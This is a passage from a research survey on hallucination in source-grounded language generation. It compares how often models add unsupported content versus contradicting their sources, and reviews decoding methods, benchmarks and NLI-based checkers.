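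Exposure bias therefore seems to cause some of the hallucinations, but not all, since most of them remained. Minimum risk training also changes the goal of training from predicting single words to producing good whole sentences, which may explain some of the gain. On familiar medical text, the original model hallucinated only about 1% of the time. Van der Poel and colleagues call the connection tentative and note that it comes from translation rather than summarization.

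The effect may also explain why beam search gives inconsistent results. In the translation experiment, the hallucination rate was 27% with greedy search, 33% when beam search kept 4 partial translations and 39% when it kept 50. A wider search is more likely to keep a beginning unrelated to the source, which can later score higher than the correct translation. But beam search was the most faithful method for BART's summaries, and on OpenDialKG it was close to greedy search.

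For grounded dialogue, exposure bias is still an untested explanation of why GPT-2 hallucinated more than the reference replies. Dziri and colleagues generated all the model replies in that comparison with nucleus sampling at p = 0.6. On Wizard of Wikipedia, GPT-2's hallucination rate was 1.3 times that of the references. On OpenDialKG, nucleus sampling raised the rate to about 1.5 times that of greedy search. Greedy search might therefore have removed GPT-2's whole excess over the references, so the excess is weak evidence for exposure bias.

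It is also unclear whether exposure bias favours additions or contradictions. An invented name draws the text towards subjects that the source does not cover, which should produce more additions. But a wrong name in place of the right one can lead to further contradictions. Das and colleagues labelled errors that followed from earlier hallucinated names in the conversation. These errors were mostly extrinsic with greedy search (3.3% of replies, against 0.7% intrinsic) but mostly intrinsic with nucleus sampling at p = 0.5 (3.3%, against 1.1% extrinsic).

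### Errors are more common where the model is uncertain

A model's uncertainty about the next word partly predicts errors. In *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, Xiao and Wang (2021) measured this uncertainty as entropy and checked whether the verbs in photo captions suited the pictures. For one system, none of the verbs with an entropy of 0.8 or less were wrong, compared with 31% of those above 4.

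The same pattern held for sentences generated from Wikipedia tables. Human judges rated 99.0% of the sentences with the lowest uncertainty as faithful, 78.9% of those in the middle and 41.3% of those with the highest.

High entropy can have two causes, and Xiao and Wang separated them by training five copies of a model. If every copy spreads its probability over the same three words, there may simply be several good ways to continue. They call this aleatoric uncertainty. If each copy strongly prefers a different word, the models have not learned what belongs there, which is epistemic uncertainty. With H for entropy and p̄ for the average of the copies' predictions, the two parts are:

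aleatoric = average of H(p₁), …, H(p₅)

epistemic = H(p̄) − aleatoric

Epistemic uncertainty was the better predictor of hallucinated objects in captions for all four systems, but its correlation with them was only 0.27 to 0.36. Models are uncertain about many correct words and confident about some wrong ones.

Xiao and Wang then changed beam search to penalize uncertainty. In image captions, the strongest penalty on epistemic uncertainty reduced hallucinated objects from 5.5% to 3.6%, but the captions also mentioned 11% fewer objects. A strong penalty on aleatoric uncertainty harmed the outputs more, making 28.4% of them generic, such as a statement that there was no image to describe.

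For the tables, a mild penalty raised the share of faithful sentences from 79% to 84% but lowered the share of fluent ones from 92% to 83%. With a stronger penalty, the share of faithful sentences was only 80%. Each setting was tested on 100 sentences, so the gain in faithfulness could be due to chance.

One example shows how the penalty works. In a sentence about Janet Gaynor's Academy Award, ordinary beam search put her own name where the film's title belonged. With the penalty, the model named the award and ended the sentence without mentioning a film. Leaving out an uncertain detail removes the error whether it is an addition or a contradiction, and the study did not count the two separately.

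### Favouring words that the source makes more likely

A more direct approach is to compare the model's predictions with and without the source. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed context-aware decoding, which raises the probability of words that become more likely when the source is present:

new probability ∝ p_with × (p_with / p_without)^α

Here p_with is a word's probability given the source, p_without is its probability without the source, and α sets the strength of the adjustment, with α = 0 meaning no adjustment.

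In their example, a source lists Argentina's football World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022. When asked how many times Argentina has won, the model LLaMA still generated "Two", which was true when its training data was written. The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation.

| Next word | With source | Without source | Adjusted, α = 0.5 | Adjusted, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% | 80% | 30.5% | 15.5% |
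| Three | 40% | 10% | 61.8% | 79.5% |
| Four | 10% | 10% | 7.7% | 5.0% |

For α = 1, "Three" gets 0.4 × 0.4/0.1 = 1.6, "Two" gets 0.5 × 0.5/0.8 ≈ 0.31 and "Four" gets 0.1 × 0.1/0.1 = 0.1. Dividing each score by the sum of all three gives the last column. The source had already made "Three" four times as likely, and the adjustment moved it ahead of "Two".

This adjustment works well against contradictions, because the source favours a particular answer, but it has less effect on additions. Suppose a summary of an obituary has reached the word "aged" and the article gives no age. The article then has little influence on which number comes next, so the predictions with and without it are almost the same and the adjustment changes very little. Shi and colleagues note that the adjustment has no effect when the prediction does not depend on the source.

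Context-aware decoding can still prevent an addition at an earlier point, by favouring words that lead to something in the article. In one XSum example, with ordinary sampling, the model wrote that the actor Pat Lally had died "aged 82", which the article did not mention. With context-aware decoding, it instead named two television series he had appeared in, both mentioned in the article.

Shi and colleagues tested the method mostly on models without task-specific fine-tuning. For the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, an automatic factuality score that combines both errors rose from 47.7 to 66.4 on XSum and from 76.8 to 87.8 on CNN/Daily Mail.

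The test on questions with altered passages comes closer to measuring contradictions. The share of answers that matched the altered passage rose from 9.6% to 37.7%, so the model still failed to follow the passage in most cases. The largest FLAN-T5 model, already fine-tuned on many tasks, improved only from 73.0% to 77.1%.

### Newer versions and their costs

*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) shows that context-aware decoding can also spoil correct answers. In one example, the question asks who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, and the passage names Michael Gambon. Llama-type models normally answer such questions correctly, and ordinary decoding gave "Michael Gambon" here. Context-aware decoding changed the answer to "Richard Harris", contradicting the source it was meant to favour. Two variants from 2025, AdaCAD and CoCoA, adjust the method's strength at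 each word but made the same mistake.

Tao and Agrawal's solution is to use the prediction made without the source whenever it is confident and the source barely changes it. This protects correct answers but does not necessarily make them faithful. In another example, the question is when the United States normalized relations with China, and the passage mentions only an announcement in 1978. Their method produced "January 1, 1979", which is true but an unsupported addition.

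In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) measured the trade-off on six models. Context-aware decoding raised the average score by 7.8 points on passages that conflicted with what the models had memorized, but lowered it by 2.1 points on ordinary passages. AdaCAD raised the score by 3.2 points on the conflicting passages and left it almost unchanged on the ordinary ones.

Their own method compares the full prompt with two altered prompts. One tells the model to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, and the other replaces the passage with an unrelated one. The method weights each comparison separately, so it can emphasize the instruction to use the passage without exaggerating every effect of the passage. It gained 7.2 points on the contradictory passages and 0.8 points on the ordinary ones.

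Lee and colleagues also ran a test that comes close to measuring additions. They gave the models passages that lacked the answer, with instructions to reply "unknown" in such cases. The new method, which favours the passage, raised the share of these replies from 44.1% to 50.0%, so the models still failed to give the requested reply half the time.

### Mutual information during summarization

The quantity behind context-aware decoding is called pointwise mutual information, and van der Poel and colleagues had already used it for summaries. Their method changes the score of a word only when the model is uncertain:

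score = log p(y_t | x, y_<t) − λ · log p(y_t | y_<t), if the entropy is at least τ

Below the threshold τ, the score is just the first term. The second term lowers the score of words that are likely regardless of the article's content, and λ sets how strongly.

On journalists' summaries with human labels, the method lowered BART's scores more for the first word of an unsupported span (by 0.13) than for supported words (by 0.07), as intended. But it hardly changed the summaries BART generated. One automatic factuality score rose from 0.126 to 0.128, and another fell from 0.232 to 0.227.

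Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information*, also found the 2022 method almost equal to plain beam search. They argued that a word can be likely because of the topic, even if it is not common in general. For an article reporting that many Scottish businesses expected a successful 2017, the 2022 method produced a summary about "a warning", and warnings are common in economic news. Chae and colleagues therefore compared each prediction with one based on three keywords from the article, and the new summary correctly said "successful".

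The average score on an automatic measure of faithfulness rose slightly, from 60.0 with beam search to 60.8. Two of the paper's authors examined 500 of the new summaries and still found errors in 46.4%.

### Choosing text that the source entails

A system can also generate several candidates and use an NLI model or another automatic checker to choose the best-supported one. Additions and contradictions should both lower an entailment score, since the source entails neither. Wan and colleagues report that an early attempt in 2019 slightly increased the number of unfaithful summaries. Their version combined several checkers and improved faithfulness in both automatic and human evaluations.

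Choosing among finished summaries cannot help if they all contain the same error. In one XSum example, the tennis player Venus Williams had been in a car accident that led to a man's death, but all five summaries from ordinary beam search said that she had died.

*Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization* (Sridhar and Visser, 2022) used this example to show the benefit of checking earlier. Before choosing the next word, the method completes each partial summary greedily, estimates whether the article entails the result, and combines that estimate with the model's probability. The new summaries correctly said that a man had died.

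Human ratings of faithfulness rose from 3.37 to 3.48 out of 5 across 50 articles, but on CNN/Daily Mail all four automatic measures were worse than with ordinary beam search. Neither study reports additions and contradictions separately, so it is not known whether checking for entailment changes the balance between them.

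## Does the imbalance hold for newer, instruction-tuned models?

Most of the models described so far were trained on a single task with a single set of references. Since about 2023, people have more often given a general chat model the source document and instructions. When these newer models answer questions from a source, their answers still contain far more unsupported content than contradictions. The evidence is mixed for news summaries, where one benchmark found about twice as much added text as conflicting text and another found that most errors were misreadings of the article.

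### What changed in training

Developers usually turn a pretrained model into a chat model in two steps. First, instruction tuning fine-tunes the model on examples of many tasks, where each example pairs an instruction with a good response. Then preference training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of response that people or other models rate highly. The resulting model can summarize an article on request, even if nobody fine-tuned it specifically for summarization.

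Instruction-tuned models should mostly stop adding unsupported content if earlier models learned to do so only from references like those in XSum. The additions may persist if they also come from stored knowledge, because a large chat model has much more of it than GPT-2 or BART had.

Users can also tell the model to stay within the source, but they don't always do so. In RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues included this instruction for questions and gave the models a sentence to use if the passages lacked the answer. For descriptions of local businesses, they asked for an overview based only on the data record and told the models not to make up information. For news articles, they asked only for a summary of a certain length.

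### Answers and summaries in RAGTruth

Niu and colleagues gave 2,965 inputs to each of six models from 2023 (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2) and collected 17,790 responses. Two annotators labelled each response, with a third review if their labels differed considerably. The two annotators agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a response contained an error and 78.8% of the time on which spans of text were wrong.

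The annotators found at least one error in 43.1% of the responses. The rate was about 14% for each of the two OpenAI models and 66% for Mistral 7B. The OpenAI models made only 7% of all the marked errors, so the benchmark mostly shows the kinds of errors that the weaker models make.

Baseless information was clearly more common than conflict, especially in answers to questions. Yamada and Arase report the number of characters in each type of error, apparently for the 900 test responses for each of two tasks.

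| Type of error | Answers to questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Evident baseless information | 23,441 | 10,820 |
| Subtle baseless information | 5,545 | 1,020 |
| Evident conflict | 2,349 | 5,812 |
| Subtle conflict | 0 | 339 |
| Baseless to conflict | 12 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |

Errors made up 5.4% of the text in the answers and 2.9% in the summaries. Baseless information therefore took up about 5.0% of the answers and 1.9% of the summaries, while conflicts took up about 0.4% and 1.0%. The ratio of baseless information to conflicts is higher for answers because the models both added more and contradicted less.

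The questions were about daily life, such as how to prepare for an ultrasound, so a model could easily add general advice. In one answer about ultrasounds, the model contradicted its source by combining two nearby facts. The passage recommends having a 3D scan between weeks 20 and 32 and says the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30, but the model wrote that they come between weeks 20 and 32.

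Some of the additions may be true. Annotators marked 29% of the errors in answers as possibly correct, but only 8% of those in summaries. If these spans take up a similar share of the text, excluding them would lower the ratio of additions to contradictions from 12:1 to between 8:1 and 9:1 for answers, and only slightly, to about 1.7:1, for summaries.

The descriptions of businesses had the most errors, with at least one in 68.6% of responses. About 18% of the marked spans in these descriptions, and 59% of those from GPT-4, came from reading an empty field as "no". Niu and colleagues count these spans as baseless information, but a reader who also takes an empty field to mean "no" would not consider them errors.

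### Errors that the first annotators missed

Later teams found many more errors in the same responses. The original annotators marked 86 spans in a set of 408 answers and summaries, and a re-annotation called RAGTruth++ raised the number to 865. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) then re-annotated a broader set of 2,675 responses covering all three tasks. A language model flagged 1,546 responses where its judgment differed from the original labels, and two authors reviewed them. The new labels have 3.1 times as many spans as the original ones, and 1.68 times as many responses with an error.

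The team sorted the 3,540 newly added spans by type.

| Type of missed error | Spans | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalization | 1,367 | 38.6% | The source calls Turkey the easiest place from which to enter Syria. The response calls it a common route for people joining a terrorist group. |
| Numeric or logical inconsistency | 900 | 25.4% | An illness affected 100 people, five of them crew. The response says 100 passengers and five crew. |
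| Inference stated as fact | 621 | 17.5% | The source discusses whether a fraternity could sue *Rolling Stone*. The response says that it cannot show financial harm. |
| Interference from prior knowledge | 286 | 8.1% | The plaintiff "Joe Doe" becomes "John Doe". |
| Other | 366 | 10.3% | |

These types correspond only roughly to additions and contradictions. If we count the generalizations and inferences as additions, and the numeric errors and interference from prior knowledge as contradictions, there are 1,988 additions and 1,186 contradictions, or 1.7 to 1. Some errors would be in the wrong group. For instance, the response about the fraternity also reversed the source's reasoning about how being a public figure affects a lawsuit.

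Additions would still be more common among the missed errors, but by a much smaller margin than in the original labels for answers. The original annotators may have been more likely to notice an invented detail than a small change to a number. The new spans also include the business descriptions, so the two ratios are not directly comparable.

The tenfold increase in RAGTruth++ probably reflects a stricter standard as well as closer reading. Readers could disagree about whether "common route" goes beyond "easiest place to enter." In the broader set, responses that the language model did not flag kept their original labels. Yu and colleagues checked 70 of these and found more than 98% accurate.

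### Summaries with more misreadings than additions

The main contrary evidence comes from *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 14 models and nine tasks. One task was to summarize 1,278 CNN/Daily Mail articles. GPT-3.5 split each summary into separate facts and judged whether the article entailed each one. Its judgments agreed with human labels for 91 of 100 facts.

The team studied errors by the more capable models, those with a utility score (the average share of supported facts, with refusals counted as zero) of at least 0.85. By the published scores, ten models qualified. GPT-3.5 had rejected some of these models' statements, and the team labelled 100 of them by hand, after discarding any where entailment was ambiguous or GPT-3.5 had split the summary badly. They classed 83 as intrinsic (misreadings of the article) and 17 as extrinsic (outside facts).

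Eleven of the 17 extrinsic errors came from one small model, OLMo 7B. When the team labelled 50 of OLMo's errors, 46% were extrinsic. If the same share held in the first sample, OLMo made about 24 of the 100 errors there. The other nine models would then have made 76 errors, only six of them extrinsic, or about 12 intrinsic errors for each extrinsic one.

The benchmark's overall error rates suggest how this happened. About 9% of the facts in OLMo's summaries were unsupported, compared with an average of 3.4% for the other nine models. On these figures, about 4% of OLMo's statements were outside facts and about 5% were misreadings, compared with about 0.3% and 3% for the other models. The estimate for the stronger models is very uncertain because it depends on six statements, but it suggests that better models mostly stop adding outside facts to news summaries and continue to misread the article.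 The toy model predicts the same reversal when the source covers nearly everything a language model writes.

OLMo's additions do not look like facts remembered from training. The team checked each addition that contained a specific fact against ten relevant documents from the pretraining data and found no evidence for any of them. About 30% of OLMo's additions gave information about time, such as a date. OLMo may have learned that news summaries often mention a day or date and filled one in, much as models trained on Gigaword do.

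Misreadings were not the main error in every task. When models simplified texts for the same benchmark, 49 of the 100 unsupported statements inserted new information, 49 replaced existing information, and 7 left something out in a way that changed the meaning. Some had more than one of these errors. Most of the insertions introduced a new idea. Insertions may have been more common here than in the news summaries because adding explanations can make a text easier to read.

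### Why the results for news differ

The two benchmarks give opposite results even on news alone. RAGTruth has 1.9 characters of baseless information for every character of conflict, while Ravichander and colleagues found about five intrinsic errors for every extrinsic one. The articles are not an obvious cause, since both benchmarks used CNN/Daily Mail, which supplied two-thirds of RAGTruth's news inputs.

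The six models in RAGTruth, or close versions of them, are also among the ten whose errors Ravichander and colleagues studied, but each model's share of the errors is different. Mistral 7B made 40% of the marked errors in RAGTruth's news summaries and the two OpenAI models made only 7%, so weaker models have a large influence on the ratio. This probably explains part of the gap, but is unlikely to explain all of it, because even OLMo, the weakest of the ten, made slightly more intrinsic errors than extrinsic ones.

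Counting characters also gives more weight to additions, because an invented sentence may take up a hundred characters and a wrong number only two. But length alone would explain the difference only if the average addition were about nine times as long as the average conflict. A long addition would also often contain several separate facts, which would raise its count in the other benchmark.

Differences in labelling therefore probably explain much of this. In one of RAGTruth's source articles, a couple divorced in 1968, and the woman had no contact with the surviving members of her ex-husband's band until she met them at a premiere in 2006. A model wrote that the couple "later reconciled" and attended the premiere. Niu and colleagues call this baseless, since nothing in the article supports a reconciliation. Someone using the other scheme could reasonably call it intrinsic, because the error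 seems to come from a misreading of who met whom.

Discarding ambiguous cases could also lower the extrinsic share, because it is hard to decide whether an article entails an inference that goes slightly beyond it. RAGTruth includes such inferences as subtle baseless information, but Ravichander and colleagues may have removed many of them before counting. The 83% is also not a rate of contradictions, because an intrinsic error need not contradict the article, as with the labels of Maynez and colleagues.

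### Inferences from conversations

Inferences strongly affect the results for conversation summaries. In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) asked GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a smaller instruction-tuned model, to summarize short dialogues. They compared the models' errors with those of BART models fine-tuned on the task.

In one dialogue, Greg calls Betsy "honey", says he has to work late and asks her to pick up Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary called Johnny "their son". This is likely, but neither of them says so. Ferracane and colleagues call this a circumstantial inference, meaning a plausible conclusion from indirect evidence. Such inferences made up about 38% of the newer models' errors and only 1% of BART's.

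The share of logical errors, by contrast, fell from more than half of BART's errors to 17% for the newer models. This category includes events in the wrong order and incorrect verbs or negations, so many of these errors would contradict the source. In these summaries, then, the newer models' errors seem to have shifted from misreading the source towards adding to it, the opposite of the stronger models' shift on news.

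The newer models still misread some dialogues. Both generations made errors about who did what, but 95% of BART's errors of this kind involved unclear or wrong pronouns, while 58% of the newer models' errors attributed a statement or fact to the wrong person. In one dialogue, a speaker asks the other to call or email, and the summary reverses the roles.

Whether "their son" is an error depends on the standard of entailment. It might count as supported under the lenient guidelines of the first textual entailment challenge. Ferracane and colleagues consider many such inferences reasonable in ordinary conversation. They worry more about medicine, where a model might infer from talk of blood sugar that a patient has diabetes.

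In one fact-check, about 23% of GPT-4's dialogue summaries had at least one inconsistency, compared with less than 5% of GPT-3's news summaries in earlier research. Speakers leave out what they both already know, so a model summarizing their dialogue for an outsider may fill in the gaps.

*TofuEval* (2024) asked models to summarize what a long dialogue said about a particular topic. When the dialogue barely mentioned the topic, the models added significantly more outside information. GPT-3.5 was an exception and added far less than the others on such topics. Asking for more than the source covers seems to encourage additions, but a model can learn to avoid them.

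### Additions that readers might welcome

Some newer models add content that is true or easy to infer, so how they compare depends on what is counted. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) annotated 750 summaries by ten models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They chose passages where automatic checkers often disagreed about the summaries, so the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

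They separated "benign" hallucinations, which common sense, reasoning or world knowledge supports, from "unwanted" ones. An unwanted hallucination is intrinsic if the passage contradicts it, and extrinsic if it is neither supported by the passage nor factual. A third label, "questionable", covers cases that people might reasonably dispute.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an unwanted hallucination in 48.0% of its summaries, which tied it for third place among the ten models. Including questionable and benign hallucinations raised its rate to 82.7% and moved it down to seventh. The most serious problem was a benign hallucination in about 21% of its summaries, compared with about 13% of GPT-4o's.

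The main results combine intrinsic and extrinsic errors, so they do not give a ratio of additions to contradictions. Even counting the two separately would leave out benign additions, which are as unsupported as the false ones. Annotators also agreed less on finer distinctions, with agreement of 0.75 on whether a summary was consistent or had an unwanted hallucination, but 0.68 when benign hallucinations were a separate class.

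### Text written from data

Recent studies of text written from data records use different sets of labels for mistakes, which can give very different impressions of the imbalance. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) used language models as judges and sorted the mistakes into six broad categories. It left labels that explicitly named a contradiction out of all six because they were rare.

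The models may still have contradicted the data often. The six categories include reversed relations, incorrect relations, and wrong entities or values, and many of these mistakes would contradict the record. Unsupported and overly specific statements go into a separate hallucination category. A reader who compared only the labels "hallucination" and "contradiction" would find an enormous imbalance, much as in the first version of BEGIN, because most of the contradictions have other labels.

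Other studies label the two errors more directly. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) separates facts that contradict the data from facts that a reader cannot check against it. It also has a category for statements that are technically true but misleading, for example because they leave out something important. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) gives its judging model nearly the same categories. In its example, a text calls an actor popular and Indian, but the record mentions neither. Both claims count as uncheckable, a label close to unsupported addition.

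### Answers that cite videos

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more recent system, also made many more additions than contradictions. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, asked it medical, economic and general questions and told it to support its claims with YouTube videos. They collected 11,943 pairs of a claim and the video cited for it. Three language models then judged each claim against the video's transcript, title, description and upload date.

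The three judges labelled only 4.1% to 18.9% of the unsupported claims as contradictions, depending on the judge and the subject. They seemed to disagree about the rest. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast called most of the unsupported claims "unverifiable", meaning that the claims gave specific details found nowhere in the evidence. GPT-5.2 called most of them "overstated", meaning that the claims exaggerated the certainty or scope of statements in the video.

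The disagreement looks different when the error types are converted to shares of all claims. The table does this for the general questions.

| Judge | Contradicted | Unverifiable | Overstated | All unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 4.2% | 0.4% | 6.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.9% | 4.9% | 0.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.7% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.7% |

The judges found similar rates of contradictions and unverifiable details, though not necessarily in the same claims. Most of the difference between the judges comes from overstatements, which GPT-5.2 reported at least 15 times as often as the others. It may have detected exaggerations that the others missed, or it may have been too strict. Human annotators checked two small samples of claims, and one annotator accepted 12 claims that GPT-5.2 had rejected.

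An overstatement usually goes beyond the source without contradicting it. If a video says a treatment may help and the claim says it does help, the claim is neutral in NLI terms. If overstatements count as additions, GPT-5.2's ratio of additions to contradictions is about 10 to 1 for the general questions. If only the unverifiable details count, the ratio is about 3 to 1, close to the 4 to 1 from Gemini 3 Flash.

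Contradictions were rarest on medical questions. Gemini 3 Flash rejected 272 of the 7,084 medical claims, of which about 21 were contradictions and about 223 were unverifiable details. An invented percentage or dosage can make medical advice sound more authoritative, and few users would search through a long video to check it.

Some of these additions may not be errors, because the judges saw only text. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello gave Gemini 3 Flash access to the videos for about 1,000 claims, half of which it had previously found unsupported. The number of unsupported claims fell by about 125, or a quarter. Even if all of those had been labelled unverifiable, additions would still outnumber contradictions by a wide margin.

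The audit also cannot show how the claims came about. Gemini may have drawn on a relevant video and added a detail, or it may have cited a video that had little to do with the claim. The second possibility is more a failure of search than of writing from a source, but it would also appear as an unverifiable claim.

### Evidence on the latest models

Human-labelled evidence lags behind new models. The 2026 re-annotation of RAGTruth and the character counts by Yamada and Arase both use responses from 2023 models. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that labels sentences the source contradicts separately from sentences it does not mention. The benchmark's answers come from Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and an unnamed commercial model released in 2024.

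Chen and colleagues also selected questions for which the commercial model's answer shared few words with the expected answer, to find more hallucinations. About 35% of the responses in the benchmark contain one. Selecting questions this way makes the benchmark useful for testing automatic checkers but less useful for estimating how often models make each error. An answer that differs from the expected one may be more likely to contradict the source than a correct answer with an extra detail.

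For more advanced models, the balance between adding to a source and contradicting it may depend increasingly on the source. Bang and colleagues observe that ordinary summarization has become easier for many of these models, but they still struggle with noisy sources and sources that contradict widely accepted facts. In a test called FaithEval, models given passages that contradicted such facts often answered from general knowledge and so contradicted the passages, as T5 did with the passages that Longpre and colleagues altered.

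## Do automatic checkers catch additions as well as contradictions?

Human labelling is slow and expensive, so evaluations of new models rely heavily on automatic checkers. A checker that flags only contradictions misses most additions. Checkers designed to detect unsupported text find many more additions, but they often miss statements that reuse the source's words to say something different.

### Two rules for using an NLI model

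An NLI model takes a premise and a hypothesis and returns three probabilities, for entailment, neutral and contradiction, which add up to 1. To check grounded text, a program supplies the source as the premise and a sentence of the output as the hypothesis. It also needs a rule for turning the probabilities into a decision:

- The contradiction-only rule flags a sentence if contradiction is the most probable relation.
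- The not-entailed rule flags a sentence unless entailment is the most probable relation, or unless its probability passes a set threshold.

The rules differ in how they treat neutral sentences, and most additions are neutral. Given the passage on New York's boroughs, a perfect NLI model would label "Staten Island has more residents than any other borough" as neutral, so only the not-entailed rule would flag it.

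In BEGIN's development set, raters labelled 269 replies as hallucinations and 5 as contradictions. A perfect contradiction detector would catch 5 of these 274 replies, or 1.8%. Even if one in ten of the hallucinations also contradicted its evidence, the detector would catch only about 12% of the replies.

The not-entailed rule would catch all 274, but it would also flag 51 off-topic and 230 generic replies. About 41% of its flags would therefore fall on generic replies such as "New York is quite a place". Some of these flags would be justified, since Dziri and colleagues note that 78% of the generic replies may also contain hallucinated information.

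### NLI classifiers on the first BEGIN

Real NLI models are far from perfect. Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and T5 as classifiers on MNLI, a collection of 433,000 labelled sentence pairs, and on 7,900 artificial examples of BEGIN's five labels. When they merged hallucination, off-topic and generic into "neutral", the best classifier labelled 71.0% of the development set correctly. They put human accuracy at about 90%.

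The 71% is also close to the 65.8% a program would score by always answering "neutral", since that is the share of neutral replies in the set. BERT trained on MNLI alone scored 67.2%.

The classifiers did learn something. The best one had an F1 score of 52.6 out of 100, averaged equally over the three labels, while always answering "neutral" would score about 26. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases found.

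All the BERT versions the team tested did badly on contradictions. The one trained on MNLI predicted too many, and the one trained on artificial examples missed most of them. Training on both helped, but the classifier still labelled most contradictions as hallucinations. The set contained only five contradictions, so these results depend on very few replies.

Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct. One source sentence describes archery as historically used for hunting and combat, and the reply denies that "you" did archery while hunting or in combat. Raters labelled the reply a hallucination, but two of the three BERT versions labelled it a contradiction. Dziri and colleagues suggest that the negative word in the reply caused the error, but a reader who takes "you" to mean people in general could reasonably call the reply a contradiction too.

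Mistaking hallucination for entailment matters more, because additions then go undetected. According to one source sentence, early skiers used one long pole or spear. The reply was "they were the first to use a long pole or spear". The claim that they were first is an addition, but the rest of the wording comes from the source, and all three versions labelled the reply as entailed.

### NLI classifiers on news summaries

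Maynez and colleagues classified XSum summaries with a larger BERT model, also trained on MNLI. The table compares the model's output with human judgments of the same summaries.

| Written by | Hallucinated (human judgment) | Not entailed (classifier) | Contradicted (classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 75.3% | 61.6% | 27.2% |
| TConvS2S | 78.5% | 70.4% | 33.0% |
| TranS2S | 79.3% | 65.4% | 25.6% |
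| BertS2S | 73.1% | 58.2% | 20.4% |
| Journalists | 76.9% | 67.2% | 20.0% |

The contradiction-only rule would find at most 26% to 42% of the hallucinated summaries, even if every summary it flagged were hallucinated. The number flagged by the not-entailed rule is much closer to the human totals.

Many of the journalists' supposed contradictions were probably additions that the classifier mislabeled. These errors don't affect the not-entailed rule, which flags both neutral and contradictory summaries.

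The classifier could produce a similar total while flagging the wrong summaries. Its entailment probability had a correlation of 0.43 with human judgments of faithfulness, where 1 would be perfect. This was still more than twice the correlation for ROUGE-1 (0.20), which counts words shared with the reference summary.

The classifier also helped somewhat in choosing between summaries. When Maynez and colleagues used it to pick the most strongly entailed of the four systems' summaries for each article, 31.5% of the chosen summaries were faithful, compared with 26.9% for BertS2S alone. But they warn that a system could easily exploit such a score by copying the article's first sentence, which the article always entails.

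### Scores that rise with copying

In the 2022 version of BEGIN, Dziri and colleagues tested measures of shared words and similar meaning, as well as Q², which generates questions from a reply and checks whether the source gives the same answers. On every measure, unsupported replies that copied heavily from the source scored higher on average than supported replies that paraphrased it.

Longer sources caused further trouble. For conversations from CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, the measures gave supported replies nearly the same scores as unsupported ones.

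Dziri and colleagues also tested classifiers with the new labels, and none had an average F1 above 46. T5 trained on MNLI scored only 34.6, which they attribute to NLI datasets' focus on direct contradictions.

The label matching probably contributed to the low score. It paired "contradiction" with "not attributable" and "neutral" with "generic", so a model got no credit for correctly judging an addition to be neutral. In effect, this tested the contradiction-only rule, so the score is weak evidence of how well the same model would have done with the not-entailed rule.

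Checkers' reliance on shared words should make contradictions harder to catch than additions, because an addition usually brings in new words while a contradiction may change only one. In one example from the first version of BEGIN, the source says broccoli is often boiled or steamed but sometimes eaten raw. The reply, "Broccoli can be eaten raw but not boiled", contradicts the source using almost entirely the source's own words. The 2022 labels combine the two errors, so they can't be used to test this directly, but later studies can.

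### Training on artificial errors

Another way to build a checker is to train it on examples of errors. Few human-labelled examples existed in 2019, so Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, made their own from CNN/Daily Mail articles for a checker called FactCC:

1. Take a sentence from an article and treat it as a correct claim.
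2. Make further correct claims by translating the sentence into another language and back, which changes the wording.
3. Make incorrect claims by negating a sentence or by swapping a name, number or pronoun for another. The new names and numbers come from the same article.

In one incorrect claim, "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" became "Charlton coach Bordeaux". The procedure produced about a million examples, half of them incorrect.

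FactCC reached a balanced accuracy of 74% on 503 hand-labelled summary sentences. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on correct sentences and the accuracy on incorrect ones, so guessing scores 50%. The same kind of BERT model scored only about 52% when trained on NLI or fact-checking data.

But the team had removed the neutral examples from both of those datasets, so the comparison models never learned what a neutral claim looks like. FactCC's incorrect claims also contained no names or numbers from outside the article. These choices are reasonable for CNN/Daily Mail summaries, which rarely add outside material, but poor for XSum.

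Goyal and Durrett tested the mismatch on both datasets. They trained checkers on two artificial sets and on 2,000 of the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues had labelled. The first artificial set had FactCC-style examples, and the second used a paraphrasing model's tenth-best output, which is more likely to contain an error than its best.

| Training examples | Test examples | Balanced accuracy |
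|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Unseen artificial examples | 91–98% |
| Artificial | Real CNN/Daily Mail summaries | At most 77% |
| Artificial | Real XSum summaries | 51–54% |
| Human-labelled XSum | Real XSum summaries | 66–79% |
| Human-labelled XSum | Real CNN/Daily Mail summaries | At most 56% |

The checkers learned to recognize artificial errors almost perfectly but did little better than guessing on real XSum summaries. Training on real examples helped a lot on XSum, but not on the other dataset. Labeling individual words also helped, raising the XSum score of Goyal and Durrett's own checker from 70.9% with one label per summary to 78.7%.

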